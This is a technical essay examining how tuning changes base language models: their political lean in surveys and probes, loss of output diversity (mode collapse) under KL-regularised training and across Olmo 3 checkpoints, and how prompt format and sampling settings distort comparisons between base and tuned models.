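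The variance figures don't settle whether political lean comes from pretraining or tuning, because they depend only on how evenly a model's answers split, whatever the reason. If a model gives the conservative answer to a share p of the questions, the variance of its answers is 4p(1 − p). The Falcon and Qwen base models scored 0.97 and 1.00, compared with 0.79 for the median voter and an expected 0.98 for 46 coin tosses. The two models' answers were therefore more evenly split than a typical voter's, and their variance was indistinguishable from that of coin tosses.

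The corpus audit gives another reason to doubt that the base models' centrist survey results reflect a political position. On all eight issues, more documents took the left-wing side than the right-wing one. A base model that reproduced those proportions would give the left-wing answer most often on every issue, and because Aldahoul and colleagues kept only the most frequent answers, it would score far to the left. Unless the corpora behind Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 are politically very different from the four in the audit, these base models' survey answers don't reflect the political balance of their pretraining data. It seems more likely that the answers have little to do with politics, like the near-uniform answers that base models gave to census questions.

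Unlike the other two models, Llama 3.1 70B had a liberal lean before tuning. Its base version gave the conservative answer to only 26% of the 2022 questions, and random guessing would produce a share that low less than 1% of the time. Tuning also moved it the least. The larger shifts in the other two probably include the effect of learning to answer survey questions at all, so Llama's shift may be the better estimate of how much tuning changes a model's politics, although it comes from only one model.

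*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of attitudes to countries, found a similar pattern. Six of seven base models were close to neutral, with a spread in favourability of 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points, compared with 7.7 to 33.6 points in their tuned versions. The small spread could again mean that the base models hardly responded to the question. However, in six of the seven families, the direction of the tuned model's lean was consistent with who had made it. Qwen's base model, pretrained mainly on Chinese text, scored −0.15 for favourability towards China, not significantly different from zero, and the tuned version scored +2.91. Becoming better at answering questions wouldn't by itself produce that change, unless the base model already had a preference that the test failed to detect.

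The exception was the base version of GLM 4, whose spread of 19.9 points fell to 3.8 after tuning. The paper suggests that this "base" model had already been trained on instruction data. If so, someone who used it as a baseline would have concluded that tuning makes models more even-handed.

### Partisan voices and balanced lists

Surveys make a model choose an answer, whereas Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, let the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B freely continue 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". Given the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote in the voice of that conservative think tank. The tuned model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on both sides. It described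 the Heritage Foundation from the outside, calling it a conservative organisation and giving a numbered list of its positions.

Tam's examples are good evidence that the base model can write as a partisan of either side, which fits Kang and colleagues' description of a base model as a mixture of speakers. But Tam doesn't count how often the model wrote as each, so the examples can't show whether its writing is balanced overall or leans left.

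Tam also looked inside the two models, using a linear probe. This is a direction ω in the space of a network's internal activations, chosen to separate two groups. The score of a text is

s = h · ω

where h is the activation vector that the text produces at one layer. Tam trained the probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It worked well on them, giving a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. On the 84 openings, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 and the tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07. Tam interprets this as alignment training compressing a partisan signal that the base model already had.

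The weakness is that the probe was fitted to the tuned model's activations. Tuning changes how a network represents text, so the direction that separates the parties in the tuned model may separate something else in the base model. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore have no partisan meaning of their own, and that scores with such a meaning would require a probe trained on the base model.

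The fall in spread may not be specifically political either. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of recurring patterns, to break the activations down into features. The 84 openings activated 706 different features in the base model but only 244 in the tuned one. If tuning made the activations more alike overall, their spread would shrink along many directions, including the partisan one. Measuring the spread along a few hundred random directions would show whether the partisan direction shrank more than most.

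Even the tuned model's scores are hard to interpret. They averaged 0.169, well above the 0.080 for Republican tweets, although the model's text was politically balanced. Tam attributes most of this offset to the average position of the tweets used to train the autoencoder, and some of it to a feature for formal, numbered writing, which Republicans in the sample used more. A probe that works well on tweets can pick up style as well as politics on other kinds of text. The completions are therefore better evidence of the change than the probe scores.

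Tam suggests that chatbots' left-wing survey results may come from the format, because a model that would otherwise present both sides has to pick one. This is probably part of the explanation. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five other tuned models real political questions from ChatGPT users, then had three language models judge their answers and ChatGPT's originals. In each of the six sets, the judges called between 64% and 81% of the answers neutral, but liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by between 6 and 24 percentage points of all answers. The judges often disagreed with one another, and since they were tuned models themselves, they may have rated answers that shared their own lean as neutral. Still, some lean seems to remain when a model can hedge.

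### Which findings fit together

Most of these findings can be true at once. A corpus can lean moderately left while containing plenty of conservative writing. A base model trained on it would write as both left-wing and right-wing partisans, more often left-wing, and might still give nearly random answers to a survey. Tuning could then teach the model to present both sides where possible and to pick the liberal option when it must choose.

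Ceron and colleagues suggest that the lean is largely in place after pretraining, while Aldahoul and colleagues attribute most of it to tuning. Their different methods could explain the disagreement. Ceron and colleagues averaged thousands of answers over several wordings, which can detect a weak lean. Aldahoul and colleagues kept only the most frequent answer to a single wording, which discards how strong each preference was. For example, the Falcon 2 base model had significant stances on six of the eight issues in the first study, but the Falcon 3 base model was near the centre in the second. The versions and the questions also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

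A better test would measure political lean separately from the ability to answer questions. Suppose a model agrees with liberal proposals at a rate a, and with their conservative opposites at a rate c. Its lean is then

L = ½ [ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(c / (1 − c))]

A habit of agreeing with everything raises both terms, so it largely cancels. The same formula, applied to uncontroversial statements and their absurd opposites, gives a measure R of how strongly the model responds to content at all. Here are some invented numbers:

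| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with liberal proposals | 60% | 90% |
| Agrees with their conservative opposites | 50% | 20% |
| Lean, L | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Agrees with sensible statements | 65% | 99% |
| Agrees with their absurd opposites | 45% | 1% |
| Responsiveness, R | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| L / R | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The lean grows about ninefold, and a survey would show the model moving from near the centre to the far left. But responsiveness grows even more, so the ratio of lean to responsiveness (L/R) falls slightly. In this case, tuning would mainly have made an existing lean visible. If L/R rose sharply instead, tuning would have added something political. Both conclusions rest on the assumption that tuning would sharpen political and uncontroversial answers about equally. Researchers could check this on factual questions of varying difficulty.

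Olmo 3 is the obvious model to test, because its developers have published the checkpoints and data for every stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) has already traced a non-political bias, a preference for the harmless option, across its training stages. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the bias stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped at preference optimisation. In the Think model, which went through the same stages, it stayed near the base value throughout. Preference optimisation used rankings of chat responses for the Instruct model and rankings of reasoning quality for the Think model, so the content of the preference data probably mattered more than the training method.

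If political lean followed the same pattern, with L/R jumping at preference optimisation in the Instruct model only, the likely source would be the choice of preferred chat responses. If L/R were already at its final level in the base model, the likely source would be pretraining. A jump at supervised fine-tuning would point to the dataset with the 6.28 ratio.

As a separate check, researchers could sample thousands of Olmo 3's base model's continuations of neutral openings on many topics. They could label these with the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used on the corpus, so that its errors affect both sides of the comparison in similar ways. If the base model reproduces Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio of 1.77, about 64% of its partisan continuations should lean left, while the fine-tuning data's ratio would give 86%. A result near 50% would be the first good evidence that a base model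 is closer to the political centre than its own training data.

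## Mode collapse measured against the base model's entropy

A tuned model usually gives less varied answers than its base model. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten short stories may get ten versions of nearly the same story. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the model's probability gathers on one or a few modes (peaks of the distribution) while other acceptable answers almost disappear. They often measure it by subtracting the tuned model's entropy from the base model's. This difference can overstate how much human variety tuning destroyed, because the base model's entropy also includes its mistakes and its uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing, which can be removed without harm.

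### How RLHF got the blame

In 2022, a post on a forum for AI safety research drew attention to mode collapse. When its author asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model's probability was concentrated on 97. The older model davinci spread its probability more widely. The author suspected that RLHF had caused the difference. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, with no reinforcement learning. The author corrected the post, but many readers continued to blame RLHF.

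In early 2023, other researchers repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF. Its answers did not cluster on 97, and in some cases it had higher entropy than the base model. The researchers also initially found a prompt on which the base model clearly had the lowest entropy of all the models. But they had used davinci as the base model, and commenters pointed out that the tuned models were built from code-davinci-002. With code-davinci-002 as the base, that clear case disappeared, but the base model still did not consistently have the highest entropy.

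A handful of prompts and three models from one company can't show what RLHF does in general. The test also covered only the next number, and a model's output can narrow in ways that don't show up in any single token. Researchers at OpenAI overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Its word choices might still have varied about as much as before, because a story can reach a wedding party in many ways. The narrowing was easier to count in ChatGPT's jokes, where more than 90% of the results from 1,008 requests were the same 25 jokes.

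### What the base model's entropy contains

Suppose a base model has learned its corpus perfectly. Let Y be its answer to a prompt and A the author whose writing that answer continues. The entropy of the answers then splits in two:

H(Y) = I(Y;A) + H(Y|A)

The first term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the author would tell you about the answer. The second is the average entropy that remains within one author's writing. Take the prompt "On Fridays we usually eat", and suppose that every continuation is either fish or pizza:

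| | Half of the authors write "fish" | The other half write "fish" | H(Y) | I(Y;A) | H(Y\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households differ | 90% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Every household alternates | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 | 1.00 |

The base model's output would be the same in both cases. If tuning made the model write like a single author, its output would lose 0.53 bits of entropy in the first case and none in the second. Kang and colleagues' description of a base model as a mixture of speakers concerns the first term, but total entropy doesn't show how large that term is.

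Some entropy comes from the prompt. If C is the kind of document the prompt belongs to, then

H(Y) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;A|C) + H(Y|A,C)

Suppose half the pages containing "What is the capital of France?" are quizzes that continue with another question, and half go on to answer it. A base model has to allow for both, which adds one bit to its entropy. Tuning the model to answer questions removes that bit without reducing the diversity of opinion or style in its output. A few worked examples in the prompt could remove the same bit without any training.

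Real base models also make errors. Imagine a question with four good answers, which share 70% of the base model's probability equally, and eight wrong ones, which share the other 30%. The entropy is

−4 × 0.175 × log₂ 0.175 − 8 × 0.0375 × log₂ 0.0375 ≈ 1.76 + 1.42 = 3.18 bits

Here are two things that tuning might do to it:

| | Good answers | Errors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | four at 17.5% each | eight at 3.75% each | 3.18 bits |
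| Tuning removes the errors | four at 25% each | none | 2.00 bits |
| Tuning removes three good answers | one at 70% | eight at 3.75% each | 1.78 bits |

The first tuned model's entropy is 1.18 bits lower than the base model's, but it kept all four good answers. The second lost three of the four and kept every error, yet its entropy is only 0.22 bits lower than the first's. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the two models had changed in much the same way.

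Removing errors can even raise entropy. If a base model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and divides the rest equally among eight good ones, its entropy is 2.17 bits, which rises to 3 bits without the wrong answer. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating the same few sentences, so a tuned model with higher entropy than its base isn't necessarily strange.

The calculation depends on knowing which answers are errors. A program can check answers to arithmetic questions, but a rare answer to a question about how to raise children may be a mistake or a minority view, and entropy doesn't distinguish between the two.

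### What a reward does to the base distribution

The training objective described earlier, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, has an exact solution. For a prompt with possible responses y, the best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective, using natural logarithms, as

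β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the only way to raise the objective is to bring π closer to π\*. Under π\*, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO's target has the same form. For simplicity, we assume the reference is the base model.

For any two responses, Z cancels:

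π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β]

Suppose the base model gives two good answers 50% each, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, perhaps for its style. With β at 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, so the split becomes 88 to 12 and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that 0.001 is a common value for β. At that value, the same gap makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so the model would give a single answer even if training worked perfectly.

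If two answers get equal rewards, the factor is 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the base model. Two correct proofs that start at 90% and 10% keep that 90 to 10 ratio whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every high-reward answer to end up with a high probability. Measured against the base model, though, the correct answers have lost no variety. Whether this is collapse depends on whether the standard is the base model's proportions or an even split. The base model's 90 to 10 ratio might only reflect how often each proof appears in textbooks.

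When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines whether tuning keeps or reverses the base model's ranking of the answers. In one simulation, the base model gave two good answers probabilities of about 1.7% and 0.3% (log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95), and the rarer one had the higher reward (1.0 compared with 0.75). The two become equally likely when β is about 0.13, and the rarer answer becomes the more likely one only below that value.

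GX-Chen and colleagues propose to fix the problem by changing the reward of every answer above a quality threshold. They pick one good answer z as an anchor and set

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for π\* cancels the reference probability of y, so every good answer gets the same probability. The method replaces the base model's proportions with an even spread over texts. This isn't neutral either, because an idea that can be worded in a hundred acceptable ways gets a hundred times the probability of an idea that can be worded in only one.

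In one test of the standard objective, a small Qwen model was trained to print a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, to which the base model gave a higher probability. With the modified reward, the model learned in many runs to print both numbers about equally often.

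The collapse is stronger than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run should end with all 1s only if the base model hardly ever printed 2. The formula also can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because it never reverses the base model's preference between equally rewarded answers. Something in the training must have caused that shift.

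Other researchers draw different conclusions from the same mathematics. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the solution as a guarantee against collapse, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. In practice, though, a model will almost never give an answer whose probability is 10⁻⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pull towards one answer to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes collapse to the usual direction of the KL divergence and recommends alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues found that either direction can lead to one peak or several, and that the strength of the penalty and the gaps between rewards matter more.

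### Why training can narrow a model further

The case of right-or-wrong rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code, is simple enough to work out in full. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) starts from the fact that without a KL penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores exactly as well as one that gives all of them. A penalty breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its errors removed and everything else scaled up:

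p\*(y) = π_ref(y) / (the base model's total probability of being right), for correct y

For the question with four good answers, the filtered model gives each of them 25%. Its entropy is 2 bits, and its KL divergence from the base model is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits. In theory, this kind of training removes the errors without changing the relative probabilities of the good answers.

A trained network can usually only approximate the filtered model, and the approximation that keeps the most variety doesn't necessarily score highest on the objective. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a problem with three correct answers. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the base model's proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher because its five extra points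 of accuracy outweigh its loss of variety.

Dymetman also built a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model conditions only on the previous symbol, so it can't use the first symbol when generating the third. Repeating one symbol is therefore the easiest way to produce a correct sequence. The base model's entropy was about 4.5 bits and the filtered model's was about 2.9. As the penalty weakened, the trained model first put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, then nearly all of it on 000, which reduced its entropy to about 0.06 bits.

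The same small model can get much closer to the filtered model with other parameters. But the version that was closest by one measure was right only 39% of the time, so a developer might prefer the collapsed one. Real language models have memory for far more than one symbol, so this limit should matter less for them. Still, when Dymetman gave the toy model enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly, ordinary training with a weak penalty led to collapse.

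### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The theory describes possible effects, and measuring the actual ones requires a model whose developer has released checkpoints from every training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all from one base model. The Think and Instruct models both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data from each other. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

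The researchers took 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values, and had each model write 16 outputs per prompt. They deleted any reasoning that came before the final answer. Their main measure isn't entropy but distance in an embedding space, averaged over all pairs of outputs:

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of output i. A score of 0 means all the outputs have the same embedding. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

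| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct lost about the same amount of diversity in total but at different stages, so no single method accounts for all of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data, which came from only two teacher models for Think and from more sources for Instruct. This explanation is plausible, but the two lineages also had different starting points. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost most of its diversity. It restored a median of 40% of that loss, so fine-tuning can increase diversity as well as reduce it.

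RL-Zero's 93% is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, even though Olmo 3's version has no KL penalty to protect it. On many of these tasks the training had changed the models very little, and a model that still behaves like its base will keep most of the base's diversity. The RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

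Any narrowing from the assistant data in Olmo 3's midtraining is missing from these percentages, since they start from the released base checkpoint.

The sampling temperature also affects the baseline. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. If each answer in the earlier example is a single token, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the share of errors from 30% to 13% and the entropy from 3.18 bits to 2.70. The lower temperature alone would remove about two-fifths of the 1.18 bits that tuning might have removed.

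The effect on Olmo 3 was smaller. At temperature 0.6, the base model's embedding diversity was on average 11% lower than at its recommended settings. The drop was 32% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Sampling the base model at the recommended settings would have made the losses from tuning look slightly larger. The choice of temperature could easily explain a ten-point difference between two studies, though not a 62% loss.

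The choice of measure matters more. Think's stories for the same prompt were much closer in meaning than the base model's, with an average embedding distance of 0.20 instead of 0.54. But their diversity score, based on a count of distinct words and phrases adjusted for length, was 0.80 instead of 0.23, perhaps because the base model often repeated itself. As with the wedding parties, stories can become more alike even when their wording varies. A researcher who counted phrases would therefore conclude that tuning had made the stories more varied, while one who compared embeddings would conclude the opposite.

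### Errors removed or answers lost

For six of the tasks, a program can check which outputs are correct, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity both over all outputs and over only the correct ones. If a model only stopped making mistakes, diversity would fall over all outputs but stay the same over the correct ones. The last column below shows how much of the overall fall also appears among correct outputs, calculated from the published averages for the final Instruct model.

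| Task | Base, all outputs | Base, correct only | Instruct, all outputs | Instruct, correct only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
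| Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Harder programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss is real narrowing among correct outputs. The paper's own summary gives lower shares for most tasks, including 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics. Its figure of 38% for MBPP looks like an error, because the share calculated from the published averages is over 60% for both Think and Instruct. A separate comparison of the structure of correct MBPP programs also suggests real narrowing, with a score of 0.93 for the base model and 0.59 for Think.

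The 10% for HumanEval is the least reliable figure. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems even once in 16 tries, so its "correct only" figure comes from a few problems that are probably the easiest, while Instruct's comes from nearly all 164. Easy problems may have fewer natural solutions. If so, the base model's figure is too low, and the share of real narrowing is higher than 10%.

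A large percentage drop in diversity can be small in absolute terms. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different outputs. A distribution with entropy H is as varied as 2^H equally likely answers, so the 3.18 bits in the earlier example correspond to about nine answers and the 2 bits to four. The Vendi score extends this idea by accounting for similarity between answers. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers scored 1.7 and Think's scored 1.3, so the base model didn't have many different ways of solving these problems to begin with.

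Much of the base model's remaining variety on that task was unreliability. Taking the most common of its 16 answers instead of the first raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think gained only 0.4 points because its answers nearly always agreed. Voting helps the base model because its wrong answers vary while its correct answers match. Entropy counts that spread as diversity, but a user would want to remove it by voting.

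The researchers ran the Think models with their reasoning switched off to test whether writing out a chain of thought made the answers so similar, and reported that diversity didn't recover. The published figures support this on 12 of the tasks, but on the three summarisation tasks diversity rose considerably. For summaries of Reddit posts, it went from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse, beating the human-written reference summaries in 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38%. Much of the recovered diversity on these tasks therefore probably came from bad summaries.

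Measuring variety across all outputs can also hide a loss of variety among the correct ones. One RL-Zero model, which had extra training on code, went from solving 1.6% of HumanEval problems on the first try to 66.5%. Its outputs as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.439 compared with 0.411), but its correct programs were less varied (0.071 compared with 0.123). The comparison of correct programs is rough because the base model solved few problems.

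### Several views in one answer

A program can't check a short story or an answer about religion, so the tasks where lost variety matters most need a different method. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that most of the apparent loss has two harmless causes. One is quality control, since aligned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful content. The other is aggregation, since aligned models write longer responses, and a single one can cover what a base model would spread over several.

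The title refers to two ways of representing disagreement. A model with distributional pluralism gives each view as often as people hold it. A model with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable views in every response. Suppose 60% of people favour a policy and 40% oppose it. A base model that matched them would argue for the policy in 60% of its responses and against it in 40%, so its choice of side would have 0.97 bits of entropy. A tuned model that always sets out both sides has zero entropy by the same measure, but someone who asks once learns more from it. Similarly, an assistant that is 80% sure of a fact does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest.

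The tuned model's responses no longer show that the split was 60 to 40, though, and nobody in them argues with conviction. Tam saw a similar change in Llama, from partisan voices to balanced lists. This loss hardly matters to a person who wants to understand the debate, but it makes the model nearly useless to a researcher who wants to simulate voters.

Aggregation can also hide a real loss. For example, a question might have four points worth making, of which a base model makes one at random in each response and a tuned model always makes the same three. After n responses, the base model has made 4 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) different points on average, which is 1 after one response, 2.7 after four, and 3.8 after ten. The tuned model has made more points than that average for up to four responses and fewer after that, because it never makes the fourth point.

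Lake and colleagues found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information, but Karouzos and colleagues found a lot of narrowing among correct answers. Both studies agree that some of the lost diversity had no value. Karouzos and colleagues, who cite the earlier study on this point, conclude that the loss is partly harmful and partly harmless, in proportions that depend on the task.

Aggregation can't explain much of the narrowing in mathematics, code or fiction, because a response normally contains one solution or one story. On the story prompts, the effective number of different outputs fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. Quality control must account for some of this fall, since a judge model rated the tuned models' stories better than the base model's in 97% of comparisons. But good stories can differ greatly, so tuning probably causes the greatest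 loss of variety in fiction.

Questions about values are harder to assess. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's embedding diversity. Aggregation could explain much of this loss, because 16 balanced overviews of a debate will resemble one another. The researchers had a classifier judge whether pairs of outputs contradicted each other. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement, and the score fell only from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Think's outputs therefore disagreed almost as much as the base model's, even though they sounded far more alike. The researchers note that they can't tell whether this disagreement reflects several genuine positions or just incoherence.

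A better test would count distinct reasonable arguments instead of measuring distances. Researchers could collect, say, a hundred responses per question from a base model and its tuned version, have people list the arguments in each set, and plot how the totals grow as responses are added. If Lake and colleagues are right, the tuned model's total should start higher and end about level with the base model's. If it levels off early while the base model's keeps rising, tuning has removed views, and fitting more arguments into each response doesn't make up for the loss.

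Lake and colleagues also asked whether aligned models offer anything that their base models can't. They put examples and rough hints about content into the prompt, and the base models then wrote responses as similar to an aligned model's as that model's responses were to one another. The hints made this easier because they supplied part of the answer. But the result fits the formula for π\*, in which tuning only reweights what the reference model could already produce.

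## How prompts and measuring tools change what the base model appears to do

The base models in Lake and colleagues' study wrote much like aligned models when the prompt included suitable examples. Given part of a quiz or a forum thread, the same models would have continued that instead. A base model's apparent knowledge, beliefs and refusals depend on the kind of document the prompt resembles, so a base model has no single default behaviour to compare with the tuned model's. Comparing the two models' internals avoids some of this problem, but the tools used for this can make a feature that both models share look as if tuning created it.

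### One question in four formats

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a base model answers "What breed of dog is the smallest?"

A base model given only a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", may ask another question instead of answering, because the text could be a line in a quiz. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) also reports base models repeating the question, adding background, or answering in a way that people don't find helpful.

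A transcript prompt is written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and stops where the assistant is about to reply. The base model will probably answer in the style of the assistants in its training data, many of which may be chatbots. It may then write the user's next message as well.

A prompt with a few examples, such as three questions about animals with one-word answers, looks like an answer key. The base model will probably give a one-word answer, such as "Chihuahua", and then start another question. It also copies the examples' length and tone, so chatty examples tend to produce a chatty answer.

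A chat template surrounds the question with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Developers use these tokens mainly in tuning. A base model not pretrained on them has not learned what text should follow them, but one trained on formatted conversations in midtraining may reply like a tuned assistant.

Prompt format alone can change a score greatly. For example, a base model might name the right dog breed in 90% of the continuations that contain an answer. If it answers the bare question 40% of the time, it scores 36%. If adding examples to the prompt raises the answering rate to 98%, it scores 88%. Someone who compared the bare-question score with a tuned model's 90% would conclude that tuning added 54 points of knowledge about dogs, when the base model already had nearly all of it.

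Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two of Alibaba's mathematical base models in these four formats. These are their average scores on five benchmarks:

| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Transcript | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The larger model's score of zero doesn't mean it can't do mathematics. The transcript also told it to put its reasoning and answer between tags, which may have hurt its performance. The high score on bare questions is unusual, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 base models answered every bare question, whereas Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when given a transcript, so no one format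 is fair to every base model.

A poorly chosen prompt format can also make tuning look more effective than it was. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, re-examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved after training with random rewards. They found that the chat template sharply lowered the base model's starting score, and concluded that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the template. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, the template lowered this model's MATH-500 score by 18 points, close to the 21.4 points that random rewards seemed to add.

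### Three examples instead of tuning

The paper by Lin and colleagues is best known for URIAL, a prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant without further training. They designed it to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Other researchers had proposed this hypothesis in 2023 after tuning a good assistant on only 1,000 examples.

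The prompt has about a thousand tokens. It begins with rules requiring the assistant to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three questions with sample answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how to interrogate a suspect, and how to torture a friend who stole money. In the answer to the last question, the assistant sympathises, refuses and suggests talking to someone.

OpenAI models then graded the answers to 1,000 test questions from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a simple question-and-answer layout and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the tuned version's 4.47. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B scored slightly higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did.

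These results are good evidence that the base models could already write such answers, but weaker evidence about what the models do without instructions or examples. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29, but the prompt contained safety rules and an example of a refusal. The researchers had modelled the examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the prompt itself introduced some influence from those models' alignment.

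Lin and colleagues also compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They had the tuned model write a reply, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals and safety warnings. It also ranked first most of the words that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua".

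The agreement is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already written. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I", almost any language model will predict a refusal. Tuning may have changed only the first word, but that change determines whether the user gets help. The models differ on the remaining 7.8% of tokens, which in a 250-token reply is about 20 places where the reply could have gone differently.

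Ranks also hide changes in probability. If the base model gives its most likely token 30% and the tuned model gives the same token 99%, the method counts no shift. It can therefore miss much of the narrowing that studies of mode collapse measure.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. Tuned models usually scored higher. GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the tuned GPT-4, and most of the gap came from the second turn (5.04 compared with 9.03). The prompt caused part of this gap, because its examples had only one turn each. When the researchers gave the base Llama 3.1 8B two-turn examples, its second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

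They also found that the sampling settings mattered more than people had realized. With URIAL's settings, which always pick the most probable token after applying a repetition penalty, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples. Adding the three examples raised the score only to 7.00.

### How superficial is tuning in newer models?

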